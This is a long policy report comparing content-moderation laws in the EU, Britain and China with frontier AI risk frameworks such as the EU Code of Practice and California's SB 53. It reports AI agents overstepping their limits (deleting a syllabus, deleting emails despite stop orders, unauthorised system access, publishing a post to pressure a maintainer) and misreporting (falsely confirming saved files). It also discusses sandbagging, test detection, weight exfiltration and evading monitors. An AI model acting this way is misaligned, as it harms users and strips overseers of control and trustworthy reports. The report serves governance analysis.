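# How content-moderation frameworks shape which AI risks regulators examine

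## What is a content-moderation framework, and how did such frameworks come to cover AI?

A content-moderation framework is a set of rules requiring online services to find, limit or remove illegal or harmful material and to assess the risk of its spread. Governments wrote these rules for social networks, video sites and search engines. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several governments have applied the same rules, or closely related ones, to artificial intelligence. The European Union does so through its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, Britain through its Online Safety Act of 2023, and China through a standard that lists 31 risks. Australia and India have also drawn on existing online rules.

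Content rules apply fairly well to a chatbot that writes abuse or explains how to build a bomb. But AI systems now also carry out tasks such as editing files, sending email, buying things and running code. Some of the harms that worry researchers most involve no offensive material, such as an AI system taking a step nobody authorised, misleading the person it works for, or carrying on after being told to stop. Whether content rules can bring these risks to a regulator's attention depends on how the rules work and what their drafters meant them to cover.

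### From single posts to whole services

Under the older method, notice and takedown, someone tells a platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform must remove it promptly or risk liability. Lawmakers used this method for copyright infringement and sex-trafficking material (American Action Forum, *Content Moderation Using Notice and Takedown Systems*, 2021). The method and the safeguards that grew up around it both apply to individual items. The DSA keeps and strengthens those safeguards. According to Eder's *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (2024), platforms must ground each restriction in their terms (Article 14), give the user a statement of reasons (Article 17), hear complaints (Article 20) and cooperate with outside dispute bodies (Article 21). Showing a post to fewer people without telling the user also counts as a restriction.

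Legal scholars came to think that this was not enough. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argued that platforms handle far too much speech for anyone to govern it case by case. More appeals would produce "accountability theatre", while the important decisions were made before any single post was considered. According to Eder, an appeal about one post cannot address the design of a recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees. It also offers nothing to people who never use the platform but are affected by its influence on elections or public health. Eder adds that human reviewers cannot keep pace with automated removals, and that the burden of holding the company to account falls on individual users.

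Under the newer method, a company must examine its service as a whole. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In this law, the phrase means risks to society from a very large service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health or security. (The EU's separate AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale risk from a model's high-impact capabilities.) Eder calls the change a paradigm shift and compares it with food and toy safety, where the state does not rely on buyers to spot dangers. Eder also explains that the comparison is limited, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of damage to public debate, and a government that imposed one would be shaping political speech.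 The DSA describes the assessment only in general terms, which leaves a regulator room to interpret the duty broadly.

Canada tried to move from one method to the other. *Differential Diagnosis in Online Regulation* recounts how its government took early inspiration from Germany's notice-and-takedown law, met heavy criticism over a 2021 hate-speech bill, and started over with a "systems-based" approach. The EU combined the two methods. Keller (2020), in *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability*, had pointed to a difficulty with this. Policymakers wanted platforms to search for illegal posts while keeping their immunity for posts they did not know about, and Keller knew of no legal system that had combined these effectively. The two goals conflict because a platform that searches for illegal posts will know about the ones it finds.

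### The parts of a content regime

Current content-moderation frameworks have seven main parts. The examples below come from the DSA, as Eder describes it, and from Britain's Online Safety Act, as the communications regulator Ofcom explained it in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024).

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated service | Who has duties | Britain: services where users share material with each other, search services, pornography services |
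| List of harms | Which material or effects count | Britain: illegal content and content harmful to children |
| Risk assessment | What the company must look for | Britain: the risk of users encountering harmful content |
| Mitigation | What the company must do about it | Britain: swift takedown, trained moderators, age checks, a named accountable person |
| Complaints | How users object | EU: statement of reasons, internal appeal, outside dispute body |
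| Reports | What outsiders can read | EU: published risk assessments and audit reports |
| Regulator | Who checks and punishes | EU: the European Commission; Britain: Ofcom, which can impose fines |

The parts depend on one another. A company whose service falls outside the definition has no duties under the other parts. The list of harms determines what the risk assessment covers, and the assessment guides the mitigation. Ofcom describes the British assessment in terms of the risk of users encountering harmful content, which presupposes a user, an encounter and a piece of content.

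### Why chatbots came under these rules

ChatGPT, which gave its users text, had an estimated 100 million active users by January 2023. In *Is it a Platform?*, Botero Arcila (2023) listed problems that language models had already caused or threatened to cause: invented facts, bomb-making advice that users coaxed out with hypothetical questions, cheap disinformation, persuasive fraud, social bias, and a leak of user data. Apart from the leak, nearly everything on that list is something a person reads. The essay likened language models to social media and concluded that Europe should address their risks to the information ecosystem, at least at first, through "current content moderation law", a line the Berkman Klein Center highlighted in its notice of the essay (2023).

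A policy commentary from the same year, *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023), took a similar view. It identified four places where someone could moderate AI: in the model's training, in a filter around the model, in the rules for its use, and at the site that hosts it for download. Its example of moderation by a host was Hugging Face, which in 2022 blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a far-right message board. Gahntz granted that an algorithm composes AI text while people write most posts, and that platforms still moderated badly, but argued that a decade of debate over online speech gave regulators a starting point. This view fits 2023 well, because that year's chatbots mostly produced text.

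Extending these frameworks to AI was also convenient, because the laws already existed and so did regulators with staff and powers. Ofcom wrote its open letter in November 2024, after an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot died, and after users of another service built chatbots that imitated real people and dead children. In the letter, Ofcom applied the Act's existing categories to chatbots without creating any new duties. A service on which users share a chatbot's output, or publish chatbots they have made, is a "user-to-user" service. A chatbot that searches several websites is a search service. A service with a tool that can generate pornography must check ages. AI material that users share falls under the Act "in exactly the same way as human-generated content".

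Some chatbots don't fit the categories these frameworks use. Many standalone chatbots fell outside the British Act in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). The problem is more basic in the EU, because the DSA regulates intermediaries, firms that carry or store other people's material, while a chatbot generates its own. An article on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2026) warned that if lawyers class this as content creation, chatbot makers would not count as intermediaries at all. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, counter that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, because it performs searches and stores users' inputs and custom chatbots. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, but The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT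 as a search engine* interprets this as covering its search function and not its conversational one.

Scholars have disagreed about how naturally these frameworks extend to AI. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes the extension as "not self-evident", while noting that EU guidelines already treat both making and spreading AI content as sources of systemic risk under the DSA. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) rates the DSA above the AI Act for regulating generative AI as a medium, a sound judgement that does not help with software that takes actions.

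Regulators also used content law partly because people already agreed about the harm. When Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised fake images of real people, including minors, authorities in several countries responded quickly under existing rules. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* attributes the speed to a settled consensus that child sexual abuse material is harmful, since only the method of production was new. There is no comparable consensus about an AI system that ignores an instruction to stop.

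AI oversight is often inherited from earlier regimes in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Four in five of the governing bodies it mapped had mandates older than the technology, and reporting duties applied wherever the earlier regime already did. The sample includes many kinds of supervisor, so the figure covers mandates inherited from any field, not just content law.

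### Three risks that do not consist of content

The AI systems discussed here are mostly agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems.

**Autonomous action** means steps an AI system takes without a person approving each one, including steps nobody authorised. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Anthropic's Claude had deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had set it to renumber pages. He recovered the files from Dropbox. The harm was the missing files, but a moderator reading the agent's reply would have found an apology. Most autonomous action is harmless and is what customers pay for, but it adds danger because people have less chance to step in before a failure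 does damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

**Deception** means behaviour by an AI system that leads its developer, user or overseer to a false belief, for instance about what it did. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it by outputs and their effects, so the term doesn't imply that the system is conscious. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding agent that told its user it had saved some files to disk. The user asked it twice to verify this, and it confirmed that it had, but the material existed only in the model's working context and was later lost. Content rules also cover falsehoods, such as fraud and disinformation, but a reader can often check those claims against the world. No content filter would flag the statement "Your files are saved", and someone would have to check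 the disk to find out that it was false.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Scheming in the wild* describes a small, everyday case in which an agent with access to an inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The failure was in the user's control over the agent, regardless of what the agent wrote.

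The *International AI Safety Report* would not count the inbox case as loss of control. It reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and in February 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale from earlier work that covers both the narrow and the broader use of the term. The scale runs from deviation (mild and easy to interrupt), which includes the inbox case, through bounded loss of control (severe but still possible to interrupt) to strict loss of control (severe and persistent). For the serious end of the scale, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the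 evidence, not a probability. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out newer ones.

Minor incidents are easier to count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 in posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last. Most of the harm was slight or reversible. They relied on material that users chose to share, a language model did the scoring, and 516 of the cases only just met the threshold for inclusion. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of agents or more diligent reporting. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller list graded in more detail by the evaluation organisation METR, scores 44 cases for overreach and for deception; 25 involved both. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. To find such incidents, an examiner would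 have to look at records of what the agent did, which content reviewers have no reason to open. Incidents can also happen before a public launch. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Some incidents involve both harmful content and harmful behavior by an AI agent. In the highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild*, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. A moderator could remove the post as harassment, but that would not address the other problem, that the agent used public pressure to get its way without its owner telling it to.

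### What "structurally blind" means

A regulator can miss a risk for ordinary reasons, such as when the law is new, staff are few, or other cases look more urgent. A regime is structurally blind to a risk when its own terms keep the risk out of view, so that even a diligent, well-funded regulator who applied every clause would miss it. Eder's account of appeals offers a parallel from platform law, where a company could hire a thousand more reviewers and still no appeal about a single post would reach the recommender system.

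The obstacle may be the definition of the service. Under the position RPC described in March 2026, Ofcom could not have examined a standalone chatbot outside the Act's categories, even if it had wanted to, unless Parliament changed the Act. The obstacle may also be the list of harms, if it covers only illegal or harmful material and a deleted syllabus is neither. Or it may be the evidence a company must produce, if that consists of sample answers with no log of actions.

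Risks fall into three grades, which distinguish structural blindness from neglect. A risk is *named* if it appears in the assessment template, which is the list of risks, tests and questions that a regime requires someone to work through. It is *reachable* if the template does not list it but the wording could cover it, and *excluded* if the scope rules it out. Only exclusion is structural blindness. For example, the DSA's reference to public security might cover an agent that damages essential systems. If the Commission had never read it that way, the fault would lie in the Commission's practice rather than the text.

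A risk's absence from a template proves little until someone has also read the scope clauses. Schwab and colleagues met the same problem in their mapping and recorded an absence as confirmed only after completing a search. Otherwise, a jurisdiction that had considered a duty and declined to impose it would look the same as one that nobody had examined. Criticism that a regime overlooks a risk also applies only to that regime, not to the whole country, because another law or agency may cover what the content rules leave out.

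## Which risks do the frontier taxonomies list, and how are they assessed?

Grading a template as naming, reaching or excluding a risk requires a list of risks drawn up without content law in mind. Four documents can supply one: a scientific survey, a European code of practice, a Californian statute and an academic classification. They overlap enough to yield a usable checklist, though they disagree on some important points.

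### What each document lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts eight risks into three groups. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. The report uses "systemic risks" to mean the results of using capable AI widely across society, which differs from both meanings of the phrase in EU law. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability. The report makes no policy recommendations and imposes no duties.

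The EU's list does create duties, at least for companies that accept it. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, in that Act's sense of the phrase. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way for a company to do this. The risks themselves are in the appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Every assessment must cover four "specified" risks:

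- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, privacy, discrimination and concentration of power. Another appendix lists features of a model or its setting that could create a risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 circumstances. These include operating autonomously, evading human oversight, resisting changes to its goals, and "colluding" with other AI systems.

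The Code also gives examples of content risks, including illegal, violent, hateful and false material, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. But a company treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Abusive imagery that a much weaker model could produce just as well would probably fail the first condition.

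California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the amount above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" by scale and by conduct. The scale is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributes. The model must also do one of three things:

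- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out information that people could already get in much the same form from somewhere other than an AI model.

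SB 53 covers deception separately, as one of four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. The deception clause applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other three kinds are loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) if someone dies or is hurt as a result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says reportable loss of control includes major property damage, but the enacted clause mentions only death and bodily injury. Property damage counts under the catastrophic-risk clause, where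 the threshold is $1 billion.

The broadest taxonomy is from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers use it to organise a repository of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also used it to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents, most of them American. The taxonomy includes several categories that the other three documents omit or barely mention, such as AI welfare and rights, environmental harm, and economic and cultural devaluation. Its category of multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, is directly relevant here.

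The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that multi-agent risks were among the five least-covered categories in the documents it examined. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency had the widest coverage. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect how directly a risk maps onto concepts that regulators already use. That would fit the idea that regulators working within inherited regimes look for the kinds of risks they learned to look for in their earlier field, but the evidence is weak. The sample consists mostly of US government proposals in English, and a language model rated the documents. The model tended to overstate coverage in documents that used governance language, so the low scores are probably more reliable than the high ones.

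### Where the lists disagree

The survey, the Code and the statute differ most on risks that come from a model's own behaviour.

| Risk | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical | All four kinds, always assessed | All four kinds, if the help is expert-level |
| Offensive cyber capability | Separate heading | Always assessed | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
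| Large-scale manipulation | Separate heading | Always assessed | Absent |
| Unauthorised autonomous action | Discussed under reliability | A source of risk | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight |
| Deception | No separate heading | A source of risk, with a definition | A reportable incident, if aimed at the developer |
| Loss of control | Separate heading | Always assessed | Evading the developer's or user's control |
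| Interaction among many agents | No separate heading | A source of risk | Absent |

The Code covers models that make hacking easier for criminals or carry out cyberattacks themselves. Under SB 53, by contrast, a cyberattack contributes to catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directs the model through every stage would therefore fall outside that clause, however much damage it caused.

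Definitions of loss of control also differ. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a strict sense and the Code a broader one. In California, a model meets the conduct part of the definition if it evades either its developer or its user. The agent that kept deleting emails while its user told it to stop would arguably meet that part, but the harm would fall far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

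Only the Code formally defines deception, as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This includes a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly on it. A single false assurance that files are saved might not qualify, because it is not systematic. SB 53 does not require a systematic pattern, but its deception clause protects only the developer's controls and monitoring, so it does not cover lies to users or strangers. A model that obtained money by lying could still fall under the statute's reference to theft by false pretense if the losses were large enough.

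The risk lists in the *International AI Safety Report* and the Code are not independent findings, so some of the agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups that wrote the Code, and Marietje Schaake and Daniel Privitera also worked on both. The Code's drafters also took existing international approaches into account. California's legislature offers somewhat better corroboration, because it reached its findings through its own hearings and a state working group. Those findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main concerns.

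### How a company assesses loss of control under the Code

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing a model that can work as an agent. Before it tests the model for release, it needs a written framework that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework.

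For most risks, the company decides whether its model poses them, but it cannot leave out loss of control because that is one of the Code's four specified risks. It must write scenarios of how people might lose control of its model. The Code suggests considering misalignment with what people intend, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking, and building other AI systems autonomously. For example, the model might copy its own weights to an outside server or disable the software that monitors it.

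To evaluate a model, the company first gathers outside information from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It then tests the model's capabilities and propensities. Both matter for loss of control, because a model may have the ability to evade oversight without the inclination, or vice versa. The tests must match the tools and surrounding software that people are likely to use with the model, and must include open-ended testing, which might reveal behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

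Loss of control is hard to test for in a way that bomb-making instructions are not, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. The *International AI Safety Report* found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The Code therefore requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise deception during evaluations, including "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. It also specifies that evaluators should have, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, and that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Even with these measures, tests may miss a model that hides its abilities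 well.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, it may express these estimates as numbers or as verbal scores such as "moderate" or "critical".

**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** For loss of control, the company must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or a safeguard fails. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a process that companies repeat until every identified risk is acceptable.

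The weak point is that each company writes its own tiers. It must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common threshold for how much ability to evade oversight is too much. Two companies could run the same test, get the same result and reach different decisions while each followed its own framework.

Some of the safeguards the Code suggests, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, would be familiar to a content moderator. Others have no obvious equivalent in content moderation, such as removing training data that could teach the model to give misleading accounts of its own reasoning, opening up access in stages, or building defences against a model that tries to undermine the company's other safeguards. The security rules treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. They call for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to make it harder for a model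 to copy its own weights out of the company.

**Reporting.** The company must give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The report explains why the company finds the risks acceptable and what would lead it to change that judgment. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These can be "trajectories", step-by-step records of what an agent did, and the company must supply any trajectory that materially informs its understanding of a risk. Such records would show, for example, that an agent had deleted a file even if its answer to the user was polite. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable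 models.

After release, the company must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

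The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for loss of control, so a model that ignored a shutdown command but did no damage would not obviously trigger any of its deadlines. The Code calls such a case a near miss if it could have become a serious incident. A company may have to revise its framework or model report after a near miss, and may include the details when it reports a more serious incident. SB 53 is stricter on one point, because it can require developers to report deception that subverts their monitoring even if no one has been harmed.

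### Who is bound, and when

Both regimes apply before the public gets access to a model. Under the Code, the company runs lighter tests at set points during development, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and completes the full assessment before the model goes on the market. In California, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved in them. The developer must also follow its own published framework and not make materially false statements about the risk. However, the provisions on frameworks and reports don't set a level of risk at which it must withhold the model.

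SB 53 is clearer about models that stay inside the company. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the legislature addressed internal use separately. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends a summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

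The Code covers internal use less completely. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer, and a signatory may not keep using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. However, the first full assessment and the report to the AI Office are tied to the model's release on the market. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would still have to cover it in its framework and its lighter tests, but the text of the Code apparently wouldn't require it to send the AI Office a model report. This matters because developers use their models before customers do. AISI has warned that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority in internal research, as well as from people misusing public products.

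The AI Act's duties apply to every developer of a model with systemic risk, whereas the Code commits only its signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) undertook to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, but Samwald and colleagues state in their objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the timetable in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

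Few other places have comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how someone uses a system as what the system can do. The Code and SB 53 are therefore demanding standards, and a content regime that falls short of them is not unusual.

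### The checklist

The checklist has seven risks. The survey, the Code and the statute all include weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capability and loss of control in some form, and two of the three include large-scale manipulation. All three also include unauthorised autonomous action and deception, but often as a cause of some other harm or as a kind of incident. The checklist separates these two from each other and from loss of control because an agent can exceed its authority openly, or lie about its work without exceeding its authority, and people may still be able to stop it in either case. Interaction among many agents has the weakest support. It is on the list because the MIT taxonomy gives it a category, the Code names collusion and conflict between AI systems as sources of risk, and tests of one model at a time could miss it.

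| Risk | What a template would have to cover |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Help with making, obtaining or using them |
| Offensive cyber capability | A model that finds or exploits weaknesses in computer systems, or helps someone else to |
| Large-scale manipulation | Attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of important decision-makers |
| Unauthorised autonomous action | Steps by an AI system that nobody authorised |
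| Deception | False beliefs that the system creates in its developer, user or overseer |
| Loss of control | Failure of people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system |
| Interaction among many agents | Harm from AI systems that collude, conflict or fail to coordinate |

The checklist excludes job losses, bias, privacy and environmental damage. These can be serious, but they do not depend on the capabilities or behaviour of the most advanced models in the way the seven listed risks do. Content regimes will not necessarily fail to address the listed risks, since a rule about dangerous or misleading material could deal with much of the first and third.

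There is already direct evidence of the behavioural risks. In its July 2026 tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. It found no real-world harm and cautioned that its test conditions had partly enabled the behaviour. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth case. These incidents show that such conduct is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

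They also show how easily such conduct can fall outside incident-reporting rules. The agents in AISI's tests tried to deceive outsiders, so SB 53's clause on deceiving the developer would probably not apply, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches might cover Anthropic's cases if they counted as serious. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Hundreds of minor cases of agents ignoring instructions could therefore accumulate without anyone having to report them. A regulator who relied on assessments before release would be more likely to notice the pattern.

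A template could name all seven risks on the checklist and still apply too late if its duties began only when the public first encountered the product. California's regime applies before release and covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Code also applies before release, but it covers such models only partly.

All three grades appear in these frontier regimes. Loss of control is *named* in the Code because companies must assess it by name. A risk also counts as named if the template lists it only as a source of another risk, as the Code does with collusion between AI systems. Interaction among many agents is *reachable* under SB 53. The statute does not mention it, but if several copies of a frontier model jointly carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage, the definition of catastrophic risk could cover what they did. Large-scale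 manipulation is *excluded* from that definition. The list of conduct is closed, so an official could not add manipulation by reading the text generously. A campaign that changed millions of voters' minds would not fit any item on the list unless it also involved something like extortion or fraud.

The grades describe what a text covers, so whether it is binding needs a separate note. They also depend on what the text's words refer to. A content rule that uses "deception" to refer to fraud or fake accounts is not graded "named" here, because that grade requires the rule to cover an AI system that misleads the people using or supervising it.

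## What does China's generative AI safety assessment test?

China's safety assessment for public AI services mainly tests what a model writes. A company asks its model at least 1,000 questions and checks whether the answers contain any of 31 listed risks, such as subversion, gender discrimination or defamation. The national standard that describes the test, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard also covers training data, computer security and the treatment of users. It does not name any of the seven risks on the checklist, although some of its broader clauses could cover them.

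### From websites to chatbots

The assessment grew out of 25 years of rules for online services. In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project). They banned nine kinds of online content, including material that subverts the state, incites ethnic hatred, spreads rumours or is obscene. A website that found such material had to stop spreading it, keep the records and report it. Non-commercial websites also had to file their details with the authorities and display a filing number.

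By 2017, regulators were assessing new technology for online news partly by its "social mobilization capacity" (DigiChina's translation), meaning its power to get people to act together. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content, applied a similar test to forums, chat rooms, short-video apps and any other service that could shape public opinion or incite people to act. According to DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), companies had to assess such a service themselves before launching it and send a report to the internet regulator and the police. The assessment covered moderators, identity checks, user logs, complaints, measures against unlawful information, and the risk of "losing control over social mobilization", which refers to crowds, not AI.

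Another regulation in 2019, which Digital Policy Alert classifies as content moderation, listed 11 illegal and nine undesirable kinds of information. The undesirable kinds include misleading headlines, hyped gossip and gore, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. New rules covered recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and synthetic media from January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that both sets of rules required services able to influence the public to file their algorithms.

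China extended this system to chatbots in August 2023, with the rules translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 9 makes the company behind a chatbot responsible as a producer of online content. China thereby avoided the question of whether a chatbot's maker counts as an intermediary, which divides lawyers in Europe. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. Websites have had much the same duties since 2000, apart from the retraining.

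The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to carry one out. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published instructions in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. In April 2025, the government issued a national standard that builds on that document.

### How a company files a service

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a company must assess and file any public AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. TC260-003 (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, 2024) required companies to judge each provision separately as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. Senior managers had to sign an in-house report. If a company did not meet a provision, it could explain an alternative safeguard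 or its plan to comply, and the overall result would be "partially met". Conventus Law notes that regulators may ask a company to change its report.

The national standard is formally a recommendation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes it as a de facto requirement and reports that companies must submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they file.

Companies had filed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through registration, a separate procedure that the regulator's local offices handle for products that directly call an already filed model.

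Developers often build an agent by connecting an existing model to email, files or a payment system, so they may be able to register the product instead of filing it. The main test examines the model's raw answers, which will not show what the model might do with these tools.

The duty to file also depends on a service's influence over people. A coding agent for software firms might be able to delete a customer's database but have little power to shape public opinion. Whether its maker must file would depend on how broadly officials read the 2018 wording, which ends with a general category for services that can incite people to act.

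### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard lists the risks in five groups, which follow the five principles in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The full text is in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or the national image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
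| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; any other kind |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of someone's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other infringements |
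| Services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but does not help the user |

Several items in the first group closely match the State Council's list from 2000, including the final catch-all for other prohibited content.

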